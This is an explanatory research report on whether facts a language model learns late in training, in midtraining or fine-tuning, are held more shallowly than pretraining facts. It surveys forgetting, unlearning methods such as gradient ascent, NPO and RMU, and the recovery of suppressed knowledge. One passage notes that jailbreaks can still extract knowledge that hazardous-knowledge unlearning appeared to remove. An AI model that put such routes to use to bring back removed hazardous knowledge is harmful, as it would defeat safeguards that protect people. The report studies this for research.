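# Does knowledge learned late in training sit more shallowly than early knowledge?

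## Training phases and the possible meanings of "shallow"

A large language model is a neural network that takes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network, which developers tune by training. They run text through the model, compute a loss that is high wherever the model gave the true next token a low probability, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how large the shifts are. If a trained model can give the date of a battle without looking it up, training has left some trace of that date in the weights.

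Developers train language models in phases. Nearly all of the text comes in the first phase, pretraining, and the later phases are shorter and use selected data. Many researchers suspect that knowledge a model first acquires in a later phase is less firmly established, and they usually call it "shallow". In this report, early knowledge is what a model first acquires in general pretraining, and late knowledge is what it first acquires afterwards, in midtraining, continued pretraining or fine-tuning.

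### The phases of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, makes a convenient example because its developers released the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) along with the finished models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the settings for every phase. These are the ones for the 7-billion-parameter model that they trained to reason at length before answering:

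| Phase | Data | Learning rate | What the training scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ falling to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | every next token |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ falling to 0 | every next token |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ falling to 0 | every next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.4 billion tokens | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | the tokens of the answer |
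| Preference tuning | 150,000 pairs of answers | peak of 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | the better answer against the worse |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, constant | a grade for each answer the model writes |

Pretraining uses a broad corpus, which for Olmo 3 is mostly web pages, with scientific PDFs and code. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximizing the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over every position t in a text. Midtraining, also called annealing, keeps this objective but changes the data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes the common practice as introducing high-quality data while the learning rate is falling fastest. Long-context extension then teaches the model to handle long documents.

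Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, targeted dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt x with an answer y, and the objective is the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over the answer's tokens. The prompt is only context, so the model is not directly trained to predict a fact that appears only there. Preference tuning raises the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, eight per prompt for Olmo 3, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reproduces the same progression on the older OLMo 2, where the only reward in the last phase is a verifier's score. One score per answer carries very little information about any particular fact, so the question about late knowledge mostly concerns midtraining, continued pretraining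 and supervised fine-tuning.

Continued pretraining takes a finished model and gives it more next-token training on new documents. Learning-rate schedules vary. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) trained a model from 8 trillion to 8.3 trillion tokens and got the best results by starting at the low rate where pretraining had stopped, 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. Every schedule that first warmed the rate up lowered accuracy. *Thomson* (2026) does warm the rate up, to a peak chosen from short pilot runs, then lets it decay slowly and reduces it linearly over the last 20% of the tokens.

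In newer models, late training can involve a lot of data and high learning rates. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports about 1.9 trillion tokens of midtraining for the larger models, after 15 to 22 trillion of pretraining. Pretraining ends at its peak learning rate, and midtraining returns to that peak before the rate is lowered. The largest model goes through reinforcement learning and then supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens, more than three times as many as in all of Olmo 3 7B's midtraining. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 10 trillion tokens of general pretraining, followed by another trillion that the developers drew from the same corpus with a stricter quality filter. A fact in that last trillion arrives late, but the model may well have seen it before, in which case it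 is early knowledge repeated late.

### What changes along with timing

A fact learned in pretraining and a fact learned in fine-tuning differ in much more than when they were learned. Training phases use different amounts of data. For example, Olmo 3's midtraining has about 1.7% as many tokens as its pretraining. The learning rate usually differs too, but it doesn't always fall from one phase to the next. Olmo 3 7B starts midtraining at about seven times the rate at which its pretraining ended.

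Training phases differ in how they repeat information, as well as how often. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates from their web data, which cut it from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. They then discarded the lowest-quality 40% within each topic and repeated the best pages up to seven times. Even after duplicates are removed, a well-known fact still appears on many pages that word it differently and surround it with different text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model went through the same examples twice.

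The wording changes too. Well over half of Olmo 3's midtraining mix is synthetic text, including Wikipedia passages with machine-written questions and answers, and Reddit threads that a model rewrote as multiple-choice items. Experiments on late knowledge often use facts that no other knowledge in the model supports. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned models on randomly generated names with random birth years, which is sensible if one wants facts nobody could guess.

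Comparing early and late facts also introduces a selection effect. An early fact that a finished model can still recite has survived training on trillions of tokens of other text, and the comparison leaves out early facts that the model forgot. Late facts have not gone through that much further training when they are measured.

### Survival and catastrophic forgetting

Suppose a lighthouse in Velmora, an invented port, first shone in 1931. One model learns this in pretraining, from scattered travel pages and shipping histories. Another learns it in fine-tuning, from fifty copies of one sentence. Both answer "1931" when asked for the year. There are at least five ways to measure which model holds the fact more deeply.

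Survival is how much of the fact remains after further training on other data that is not meant to remove it. The experimenter trains both models on, say, chemistry text, and then asks about the lighthouse again. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) measures survival by recording the loss on the target material immediately after the model has learned it and again after fine-tuning on something else. If the probability of "1931" drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the loss on that token rises from about 0.1 to 1.2. Loss rises well before the model starts giving a wrong answer, and it is still a useful measure for small models whose accuracy barely beats guessing.

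This drop has long been called catastrophic forgetting: a network that trains on new data gets worse at what it could do before. This happens because the same weights are used for many purposes, and the loss on chemistry text contains no term for lighthouses. If a weight change improves the chemistry predictions but lowers the probability of "1931", the loss doesn't penalise it. Feng and colleagues list the usual remedies, which include replaying some of the old data, penalising large changes to the weights, and limiting which weights can change.

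LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the best-known method of the last kind. It freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction requires training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Suppression and the methods of unlearning

Unlearning is training or editing meant to remove chosen knowledge while leaving the rest intact, unlike training on chemistry text, which damages the lighthouse fact by accident. The experimenter chooses a forget set, such as the opening years of two hundred lighthouses, and a retain set of knowledge the model should keep. Suppression is the fall in performance on the forget set right after unlearning, and collateral loss is the accompanying fall on the retain set.

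Suppression of a fact has to be reported alongside collateral loss, because anyone can suppress a fact by wrecking the model. Deeb and Roger therefore set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set falls by no more than 5% before comparing them. Collateral loss also measures entanglement, the degree to which a fact shares weights and features with others. If removing "1931" also removes the harbour's history, the fact is entangled. A fact is shallow in this sense if it can be removed without damaging other knowledge. The result depends on the retain set, since general encyclopedia text may show no damage where a set of facts about other lighthouses would show a lot.

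Gradient ascent is the simplest method and, according to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), still among the most widely used. It flips the sign of the ordinary training update, so each step raises the loss on the forget set. But it has no natural stopping point. The loss on "1931" is minus the logarithm of its probability, which can grow without limit as the probability nears zero, so training keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped giving that answer. Eventually the model produces gibberish.

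Gradient difference adds a counterweight:

loss = −(forget loss) + α × (retain loss)

Training lowers this total, which raises the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. The coefficient α sets the balance between the two, and when α is zero the method reduces to gradient ascent.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) goes after the missing stopping point. Its method, NPO, starts from preference tuning and keeps only the rejected answer. Write p for the probability that the model now gives to the unwanted answer and p₀ for the probability that it gave before unlearning. The loss is then

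loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)ᵝ)

This loss cannot fall below zero, whereas the loss in gradient ascent has no lower bound. Training pushes log p downward with a force of 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), where r is the ratio p/p₀. At the start, r equals 1 and the force is 1, the same as in gradient ascent. The force fades as the answer becomes less likely. With β at 0.9, the setting in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), it drops to about 3% of its initial strength by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than at the start. As β approaches zero, the fading disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

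Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's internal states instead of its output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it as a way to remove hazardous knowledge. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. RMU picks one layer and scrambles what it passes on when the input belongs to the forget set:

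loss = ‖h − c·u‖² + α × ‖g − g₀‖²

Here h is the layer's activations on forget-set text, u is a fixed random direction, and c is a number that sets how far to push the activations. The second term penalises any difference between the activations on retain-set text, g, and those of a frozen copy of the original model, g₀. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes the method as updating only the chosen layer and the two before it. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) suggests that the method works when c exceeds the normal size of the activations on forget-set text, so that noise swamps the signal, though the weights may still hold it.

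### Recovery, integration and internal change

Recovery is the return of suppressed knowledge after training on material that does not contain it. Deeb and Roger test for it by splitting the forget set in two, applying unlearning to all of it, retraining the model on one part, and then asking about the other. For example, retraining a model on the opening years of 160 other lighthouses cannot teach it that Velmora's opened in 1931. If the model starts to answer "1931" again, the year was still in the weights, and unlearning had only blocked access to it. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on those facts after the same retraining.

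The test relies on a strict definition of removal. Unlearning has removed the lighthouse fact only if nobody could tell from the resulting weights whether the model had originally learned the actual year the lighthouse first shone or a different one, such as 1932. Deeb and Roger express this as zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. Recovering the fact can show that a method falls short of this standard, but failing to recover it is weaker evidence, since a different attack might have worked. When recovery is used to measure depth, facts that return after unlearning count as deeper than those that don't.

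Integration is how far the model uses a fact in related reasoning and holds to it when challenged. A model that has only memorised a sentence saying that the Velmora lighthouse first shone in 1931 may complete that sentence perfectly but fail to answer whether the light was already working when the Second World War began, or which lighthouse first shone in 1931. A challenge can be as mild as a user remarking that the guidebook gives 1951.

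The fifth measure is how much the network's weights changed when the model learned the fact, and where. One can compute the distance between the weights before and after, count the layers that changed, or check whether a low-rank correction of the LoRA kind would reproduce the change. "Shallow" does not mean "in the first layers". A fact whose traces are all in layer 28 of Olmo 3 7B's 32 layers could be as shallow as any other on all the behavioural measures.

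Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what a layer contains. The probe is a very simple classifier trained to read information, such as a year, from the layer's activations while the model stays frozen. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is missing. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models after RMU, although jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) can still extract the knowledge.

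### When the measures disagree

Suppose unlearning leaves the traces of "1931" intact but teaches the model to go wrong whenever a question is about the age of a lighthouse. The fact then looks shallow if we measure suppression, which is complete, and collateral loss, which is almost zero. But a little retraining on other lighthouses fixes the model's answers and fully restores the year, so the fact looks deep when measured by recovery. Reporting only the first result would be misleading, and for years most evaluations of unlearning measured only outputs.

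Other combinations are just as possible. A sentence that the model has memorised word for word might be stored in a few weights that little else uses. Training on chemistry wouldn't change those weights, so the sentence would survive for a long time, but the model could only recite it. A fact that the model uses everywhere shares its weights with many other facts, and later training on any of them can disturb it. We can't tell without experiments whether sharing weights protects a fact or exposes it to change.

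### The claim in premises

The suspicion about late knowledge usually rests on an argument about weights. Deeb and Roger voice it when they guess that fine-tuning may alter a model only on the surface, in ways that are not hard to undo, and the superficial alignment hypothesis, on which fine-tuning mostly teaches a style of answering, is a close relative. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Late training changes the weights little.
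2. Weights that have changed little are easy to change back.
3. So late knowledge is shallow.

The Olmo 3 settings give the first premise some support. Standard optimisers change each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so multiplying the number of steps by the average rate gives a rough upper limit on how far a weight can move. For the 7B model, the limit is a little over 200 in pretraining, about 5 in midtraining, 0.0014 in reinforcement learning and 0.00005 in preference tuning. The net change is far smaller, especially in pretraining, where weights move back and forth.

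But total weight change may be the wrong thing to compare. Pretraining spreads its changes over an enormous number of facts, while fine-tuning on a few hundred birthdays applies all of its changes to those birthdays. Late training could therefore easily change the weights more per fact.

The second premise is true if someone has the old weights and steers towards them. Ordinary further training instead goes wherever the new data pushes, and a small change in a direction that the new data never touches could last indefinitely. So the premise needs to specify what would reverse the change, and the answer will differ between survival, where the later data is unrelated to the fact, and suppression, where the later data pushes against it.

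The conclusion also goes beyond the premises, which don't cover integration. On recovery, the premises may even contradict the conclusion, because unlearning is itself a short bout of late training. If small late changes are easy to reverse, the changes made by unlearning should be too, and suppressed facts should come back whichever phase taught them. If a late fact did not come back after unlearning, there would have to be some other explanation.

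## How long knowledge survives further training

If late knowledge is shallow, ordinary further training should weaken it faster than early knowledge. For single training examples, the evidence suggests the opposite. At the end of training, a model retains the clearest trace of the examples it saw last, while traces of early examples have usually faded.

### Single examples fade with age

Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, treated this as a question about privacy, asking whether an attacker can tell after training that a particular example was in the data. In their definition, a training procedure forgets an example if, k steps after last using it, a given attack succeeds at a rate no higher than α. For example, if the attack guesses whether the example was in the training set and α is 50%, the model has forgotten the example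 once the attacker does no better than a coin toss.

They used two kinds of attack. For image classifiers, membership inference compares the model's loss on an example with the loss of a model that never trained on it. For speech and language models they planted canaries, which are made-up sequences from a large set S, and ranked every member of S by its loss under the trained model:

exposure = log₂|S| − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

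With 1,024 possible canaries, exposure is 10 if the planted one has the lowest loss and 1 if it ranks in the middle, which is about what chance gives. Each lost point of exposure doubles the number of guesses needed to find the canary when guessing in order of loss.

Traces of the planted examples faded in every test. An image classifier was trained ten times on a small batch of them at epoch 50 of its ImageNet training (an epoch is one pass through the data, here about 5,000 steps). The precision of an attack that guesses whether an example was in the training data fell to roughly 65% after ten more epochs. A speech model was trained on planted examples, called canaries, that were repeated 20 times and removed from the data at step 50,000. Their exposure, a measure of memorization, fell from 14.0 to 5.6 over the next 10,000 steps, and to about 2 after another 40,000. A language model with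 110 million parameters was trained on canaries made of random tokens, in a single batch with between 1 and 100 copies of each. Exposure reached about 2 and returned to the chance level within 10,000 steps.

Repetition and difficulty had the most effect on how quickly examples were forgotten. On ImageNet, the attack was more precise about 20,000 steps after ten repetitions than 200 steps after one. Examples that are hard for a fully trained model were also forgotten more slowly than easy ones. The point in training at which an example appeared made little difference. Recent examples are easy to detect mainly because little training has followed them.

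The one exception came at epoch 60, when the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its previous value. Examples from just before the drop lasted much longer than examples from just after it, because an example seen before the drop moves the weights ten times as far as any later example can move them back. Language model schedules sometimes raise the learning rate instead. Olmo 3 7B's learning rate jumps when midtraining starts, so a fact that first appears at the very end of pretraining is learned through small updates, which are then followed by large ones. If the ImageNet result also holds for language models, such a fact should be among the first forgotten.

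A faded trace of an example may still be in the weights. Jagielski and colleagues gave one attacker the full training set and the exact order of the batches, so that it could rerun the training with and without the example. On a small classifier, this attacker still identified examples from epoch 5 with 97% accuracy after 95 epochs. Other attackers have trouble detecting old examples because they don't know the random order of the data that came later. Jagielski and colleagues also proved a bound for a very simple learner, which estimates the mean of Gaussian data by gradient descent. If two runs differ only in starting with v or −v, then after k further steps the divergence between them is at most 2λ(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)/k, where Σ is the covariance of the data and λ is the order of the divergence. The trace therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/k, and the bound is looser for unusual examples.

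### Facts injected during pretraining

Random strings represent knowledge poorly because nothing else in the data resembles them. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used readable passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a forerunner of Olmo 3, from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted the passages into the original data. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical words, 100 steps apart. Another forty appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and forty more appeared once. Ordinary pretraining then continued for another 1,500 steps.

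At every step they recorded the log probability of a phrase that completes a sentence about the subject. It jumped after each showing and declined until the next, so the model learned a fact by accumulating small gains faster than it lost them. To measure the decline, write ℓ for the log probability and t for the number of steps since the peak that followed the last showing:

R(t) = (ℓ at t − ℓ before the first showing) / (ℓ at the peak − ℓ before the first showing)

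R starts at 1 and reaches 0 when none of the gain is left. It falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of t, so each tenfold increase in t removes about the same share of the original gain.

This curve alone can make late knowledge look shallow, since late facts are usually the more recent ones. Suppose the share is 0.20, and compare a fact the model last saw 100 steps ago with one it last saw 10,000 steps ago. The recent fact has about 60% of its gain left, and the older one about 20%. After another 1,000 steps of training, the recent fact is down to about 39% and the older one to 19%. The recent fact loses far more, but both follow the same curve, and the recent one is still stronger.

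Chang and colleagues could check whether the curve itself changes as pretraining goes on. These are the shares lost per tenfold increase in steps by OLMo 7B, on sentences taken word for word from the passages:

| Learning rate and passage | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo's own schedule, identical wording | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| OLMo's own schedule, paraphrases | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
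| Same constant rate, identical wording | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Same constant rate, paraphrases | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

On OLMo's own schedule, the facts injected last faded a little more slowly, but the learning rate at the last checkpoint was little more than a third of the rate at the first. When the researchers gave all three checkpoints the same rate (and smaller batches, to save computing), the facts injected last faded slightly faster instead. On questions that require combining several statements, though, the share lost with paraphrased passages and a constant rate fell from 0.30 at the first checkpoint to 0.22 at the last. These numbers show no clear general effect of timing. The jump after each showing also stayed about the same size across the checkpoints, although it was larger in the 7B model than in the 1B model.

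### Knowledge that later text keeps reinforcing

Extending the lines to R = 0 gives an estimate of how much further training would erase the whole gain. The estimate is about 100 billion tokens for identical wording at the 170-billion-token checkpoint, and about 1.1 trillion for paraphrases at the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. Both extrapolate far beyond the roughly 6 billion tokens observed, but even if they are several times too low, a fact that appears only in one early burst would not last through a pretraining run of many trillions of tokens.

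The early facts that a finished model can recite are mostly facts that recurred during training. Chang and colleagues describe a learnability threshold. If a fact's appearances are so far apart that the gain from one fades before the next, the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. If the gaps are shorter, each appearance adds to what remains from earlier ones. A famous date counts as early knowledge only because it first appeared early, and its latest appearance may have come in the last few billion tokens of pretraining.

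Items learned late can look stronger or weaker than earlier ones, depending on whether the earlier ones recur. If a model sees each item once, the late items are stronger at the end of training because they are more recent. If one group of items recurs throughout pretraining and another appears only in a short final phase, the recurring group should usually be stronger because the model has seen it many times at spaced intervals.

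Cutting OLMo's batches from 2,048 sequences to 128 also reduced the estimated number of tokens until knowledge was entirely lost, by a factor of about 10 to 100 for most of the probes. Fine-tuning commonly uses small batches, so a fact may need to recur far more often to be retained during fine-tuning than during pretraining.

An older experiment on images varied practice and order separately. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (Davidson and Mozer, 2019) trained a network to answer ten yes-or-no questions about pictures, such as whether there is a red object. The researchers introduced the questions one at a time and kept practising the old ones. At each stage they copied the network, trained the copy on only the newest question, and measured how its accuracy on the others fell. They wrote accuracy as 0.5 + 0.5m, since guessing gives 0.5, and fitted the memory strength m with a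 curve proportional to exp(−βt).

The decay rate β fell with each extra round of training on a question, wherever the question came in the sequence. Excluding the first two questions, those trained for only one round faded more slowly the later they came. The questions were closely related, so later ones could reuse features the network already had. This pattern may not extend to isolated facts such as a stranger's birthday.

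### New facts in older checkpoints

The claim about late knowledge does get some support from the way a network changes over pretraining. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, argue that a model gradually comes to rely on fewer of its stored vectors, which leaves less room for new facts. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, whose output is a weighted sum:

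output = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ

The memory vectors v are part of the weights, and the coefficients c depend on the input. Knowledge entropy is the sum over layers of −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the average absolute size of a coefficient over many tokens, divided by the total so that the pᵢ in each layer sum to 1. It is high when the model spreads its use over many vectors. This affects learning because the training update to a vector is proportional to its coefficient, so new information goes mainly into the vectors the model already uses heavily.

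Knowledge entropy fell steadily during the pretraining of OLMo 1B and 7B, but the fall was small in absolute terms, with the 1B model's total staying between about 143 and 144. To test whether the fall affected acquisition and forgetting, the researchers continued pretraining OLMo 1B checkpoints on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, with the invented passages from the earlier OLMo study mixed in. They measured acquisition as the percentage improvement in log probability on those passages, and forgetting as the percentage fall in the average score on six benchmarks of science and common sense.

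| Starting checkpoint | Acquisition, rate 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Forgetting, rate 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Acquisition, rate 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Forgetting, rate 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 118,000 | 25.2% | 10.5% | 21.6% | 2.4% |
| Step 369,000 | 24.8% | 12.9% | 23.0% | 3.2% |
| Step 554,000 | 21.4% | 17.0% | 23.7% | 4.6% |
| Step 738,000 (end) | 18.8% | 19.5% | 22.6% | 7.3% |

At the higher learning rate, the final checkpoint learned less and forgot almost twice as much as the earliest one. Results there were worst for passages that appeared only once. Their log probability was lower after the training than before it, so the model had lost whatever it learned from them by the end of the same phase.

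This is consistent with the earlier finding that OLMo's ability to learn facts stays flat. The earlier study stopped at roughly 1.5 trillion tokens, which corresponds to step 369,000 at about 4 million tokens per step. Acquisition had hardly changed by then and declined only in the second half of pretraining.

The learning rate explains at least part of the difference between the checkpoints. A rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ is close to what the earliest checkpoint was already using, but it was a sudden jump for the final checkpoint, whose rate had reached the end of a long decay. At 1 × 10⁻⁴ the difference in acquisition vanishes but the difference in forgetting remains, so the jump may well not be the only cause.

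Kim and colleagues then tried to reverse the change. In the final checkpoint, they took the least active half of the memory vectors in each layer and scaled up the weights that produce their coefficients, so that the coefficients rose to the layer's average. After this edit, the model learned more from continued pretraining and forgot less. When they set the target at half the average, it did worse on both counts. But the edited model still did worse than an unedited checkpoint from the middle of pretraining with similar knowledge entropy, and the same edit tended to hurt earlier checkpoints.

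Low knowledge entropy is probably only part of the cause. The reported correlations of 0.94 with acquisition and −0.96 with forgetting add little evidence, because any two quantities that change steadily over a training run will correlate. The experiment measures how well the model learns late facts and what it forgets in the process. It does not directly test whether those facts survive, which would require another round of unrelated training.

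### A rule that a model learned early and lost

A model can also lose something that its data still supports. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained small language models of 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested a simple rule of English, that a girl's name calls for "she". After "Sue cried because", the model should find "she" more likely than "he". One model got 94% of such cases right by step 925. By step 3,500 of 4,400 it got almost none. The mix of data had not changed, and the training loss gave no sign that anything had happened. (Grokking is a network's sudden generalisation late in training, and ungrokking is the loss of it.)

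The same model still completed "Tom cried because" correctly every time, so it could handle the sentence pattern. It had switched to "he", the more common pronoun in the corpus, regardless of the name. The researchers tracked the margin log p(she) − log p(he) after feminine names, and in both runs where they could measure it reliably, it crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy. They call this displacement, meaning that a stronger competing pattern overrides the rule without needing to erase it.

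A rule's support frequency, the number of times per token that the corpus follows the rule, predicts whether the rule survives. For this rule, it measures how often "she" appears within 16 tokens of a feminine cue. In TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, this happens 1.67 times per thousand tokens, and the rule survived in all nine runs. In the web corpus, it was too rare for the counting method to detect, and the rule survived in none of nine runs. The amount of data affected how far a rule fell when it didn't survive, but never whether it survived.

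Two corpora differ in many ways, so the researchers also edited the evidence inside one of them, TinyStories. When they changed "she" to "he" after girls' names throughout the corpus, the rule failed in all three runs, and the average margin fell from +3.68 to −2.99. Accuracy on a second rule, the choice of "an" before a vowel, fell from 96% in the original corpus to 67% when they turned half of the relevant cases of "an" into "a", and to zero when they turned all of them.

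In the reverse test, the researchers added evidence for the rule. They trained new models on the web corpus with extra passages in which "she" follows a girl's name and "he" follows a boy's, at up to three times the density that sustains the rule in TinyStories. The rule did not survive in any run that passed their checks. They then put all the extra passages into the first 2,400 steps, before the usual collapse. This test bears most directly on timing, because the model gets heavy early exposure and then trains on ordinary data. The three models' final accuracies were 17%, 36% and 66%. The best of them had reached 100% while the extra passages were included, but lost the rule after they stopped.

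Learning the rule early clearly gave it no lasting protection here. It is doubtful that the same holds for large models. In Pythia, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints, the pronoun rule appeared early at every size from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but it did not later collapse in models with 410 million parameters or more.

Timing may not explain the failure to restore the rule. The extra passages used 24 names that never occurred in the tests, so a model could have learned about those names without extending the rule to others. Support frequency also works better for ranking than for prediction. Li and Sreedhar had registered a theory of where the boundary between survival and collapse should lie, and both of its predictions failed.

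### Scaling laws for forgetting, and replay

Fine-tuning and continued pretraining remove the reinforcement all at once, because the new data may contain little of what the old data taught. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the damage in 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, and recorded how far the loss on the pretraining data rose:

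rise in loss = A × Dᵝ / ((1 + Bp)N)ᵅ + E

D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the fraction of pretraining data that the researchers mixed into fine-tuning, a practice called replay. They fitted the other constants separately for each kind of text. The law's predictions of the final pretraining loss were off by about 0.5% on average.

For scientific papers from arXiv, α is 0.74, β is 0.30, A is 1,523, B is 544 and E is 0.06. With these values, the formula gives a rise in pretraining loss of about 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.11 for the largest after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens without replay. The smallest models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress. Replay has the same effect in the formula as making the model bigger. At p = 1%, the factor 1 + Bp is 6.4, and the rise for the smallest model drops to about 0.22. The benefit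 is larger for text less similar to the pretraining data. The same 1% gives a factor of 92 for synthetic mathematics problems and 3.9 for Wikipedia.

In one run, the model had seen only about 600,000 replayed tokens when fine-tuning reached its best point. That is far too few to restate what a model learns from billions of tokens, so replay must protect much knowledge that the replayed text never mentions. An item can apparently survive without reappearing, as long as the training data still penalises general damage to the weights it shares with other material. However, pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with rare facts, so a model could lose many obscure dates with little effect on the loss.

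The constant E is the rise that would remain with a huge model and hardly any new data, and it is 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining. At that higher rate, even further training on pure pretraining data would undo part of the improvement from the final learning-rate decay. This late gain is therefore easy to lose, but it is a gain in average prediction and may not involve any particular fact.

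Replay can also help the late knowledge itself. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models of 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from a target domain (mathematics, code or instruction following). Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning phase lowered the loss on unseen target text, even though the web text was less relevant. Getting the same result without replay would have required 1.87 times as much target data for instructions, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code.

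Changing the schedule made an even bigger difference. In a midtraining version of the experiment, the target data still came last, but the learning rate followed a single continuous schedule and the optimiser kept its running averages from pretraining. Without replay, this version was between 2.8 and 9.9 times as data-efficient as fine-tuning. Adding replay improved data efficiency by a further factor of 1.5 to 2.1, but it stopped helping once most of the target data had moved into the earlier phase. Much of the apparent weakness of late learning in these models therefore came from restarting the optimiser and training on narrow data.

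Kotha and Liang found smaller gains in practice with Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. Replay improved its accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and at answering questions in Basque by up to 2%. They suggest that fine-tuning without replay does worse because the first few steps are unstable and the model overfits a small sample that contains some noisy examples. They took no measurements after fine-tuning ended, so their results don't show whether knowledge learned with replay also lasts longer when the next round of training begins.

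## How easily early and late knowledge is suppressed

Several research groups have used unlearning to compare early and late knowledge. Most found that facts taught in fine-tuning are easier to suppress, or that suppressing them does less damage to the model's general abilities. But the early and late facts in these experiments usually differ in more than when they were learned, and the results vary a lot with the unlearning method and the retain set.

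### Invented people and celebrities

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*. Entity-level unlearning tries to remove everything a model knows about a person, instead of a fixed list of statements. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on invented authors and picked 20 of them as targets. They also picked 20 celebrities as targets, keeping only questions about them that the model could already answer. Each target had 20 questions, and the researchers removed one target at a time.

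The five methods tested were gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO with a retain loss, KL minimisation and preference optimisation. KL minimisation combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set, and preference optimisation trains the model to give replies like "I don't know".

When the target was a celebrity, the model's knowledge of other people and its general knowledge declined together. When the target was an invented author, gradient difference, KL minimisation and preference optimisation damaged the model's knowledge of the other invented authors more than anything else. Ma and colleagues conclude that entities learned through fine-tuning are more vulnerable. But their evidence is about damage to knowledge that wasn't targeted, and doesn't show that the targets themselves were easier to suppress.

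The same pattern appeared in the chat version of Llama 2, whose answers were scored with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. After KL minimisation, the score for other invented authors fell from 0.98 to 0.44, while the score for real authors fell from 0.93 to 0.78 and the score for world facts barely changed. Preference optimisation cut the score for other invented authors to 0.08, but the model still gave their correct answers an average probability of 0.72, so it had apparently learned to refuse questions about the whole group.

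The model learned about all the invented authors in the same fine-tuning run, from questions in the same style. The retain set in the main experiments was trivia questions, so it protected general knowledge but not knowledge of the other invented authors. This may explain part of the gap, although NPO also had a retain loss and didn't show the gap in the direct comparison.

Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *PULSE*, found a much larger difference in LLaVA-1.5 13B, a model that answers questions about images as well as text. They fine-tuned it on 100 invented people, then made it unlearn 50 while trying to retain the other 50. To test early knowledge, they made the model unlearn 20 of 45 celebrities it had already learned well. Gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and NPO all reduced accuracy on the targets in both cases. The researchers also measured the model's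 score on MMBench, a general test of skills such as recognising objects and reading charts. It fell by at most about 10% after unlearning the invented people, but by more than 90% after unlearning the celebrities.

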